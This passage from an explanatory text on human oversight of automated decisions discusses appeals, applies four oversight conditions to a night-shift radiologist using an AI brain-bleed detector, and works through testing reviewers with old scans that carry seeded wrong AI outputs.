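| Appeal | Look at the case afresh and reverse a wrong decision | How long appeals take, how many succeed, and whether officials catch seeded errors |

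The agency should also work out how many extra errors come with these benefits. If human review lowers accuracy from 97% to 96% over 10,000 decisions, 100 more people receive a wrong decision. Some agencies might accept that in return for better explanations. Others might let the algorithm make the first decision and have officials meet the people it would refuse, if the law allows it.

Appeals are valuable, but they can't replace review or testing. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 400 people, a quarter of them appeal, and officials reverse 80% of the refusals appealed. That corrects 80 errors and leaves 320. People who receive too much money have little reason to appeal, so most overpayments will stay hidden.

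### Applying the conditions to a head scan

Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding in the brain. It highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability, and a radiologist or emergency doctor makes the diagnosis. The next table applies the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues to an imaginary hospital where one radiologist uses such a tool at three in the morning.

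| Condition | What the hospital finds | What it could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to change the outcome | She can correct the report, but the AI's alert reaches the surgeons before she has read the scan | Mark the alert as unconfirmed and give her a direct line to the surgeons |
| Sufficient knowledge | She sees the scan and the probability, but not the patient's earlier scans or the tool's known weaknesses | Show the earlier scans and list the kinds of bleeding the tool tends to miss |
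| Self-control | She is in the tenth hour of her shift | Shorten night shifts or add a second reader |
| Fitting intentions | She has to write an explanation only when she overrules the AI | Ask for short explanations of some agreements too |

The last row is based on a warning from Sterz and colleagues that accountability can backfire. Someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass, especially if she isn't sure she could justify her objection.

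This checklist can reveal obvious obstacles, but it can't show how many errors the radiologist will catch. Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions mainly by argument, and they say considerable research is still needed to link particular working conditions to effective oversight. So the hospital should also test the radiologist, using old scans with confirmed diagnoses because a fake emergency in the live queue could delay a real patient's treatment. A colleague would cover the real patients during the test.

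Suppose the hospital tests its radiologists with 60 old scans that have wrong AI outputs, mixed in with scans that have correct ones. It shows them half of the 60 during the day and half at night. They catch 45 of the 60 errors, or 75%, but 27 of 30 by day and only 18 of 30 at night. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the two shifts were equally good. The night scans might have been harder, so the hospital should swap the two sets and repeat the test. If the gap remains, the head of department has to decide whether to pay for a second reader at night or accept the extra errors. The hospital should record that decision under her name so that the night radiologist doesn't take the blame for it.
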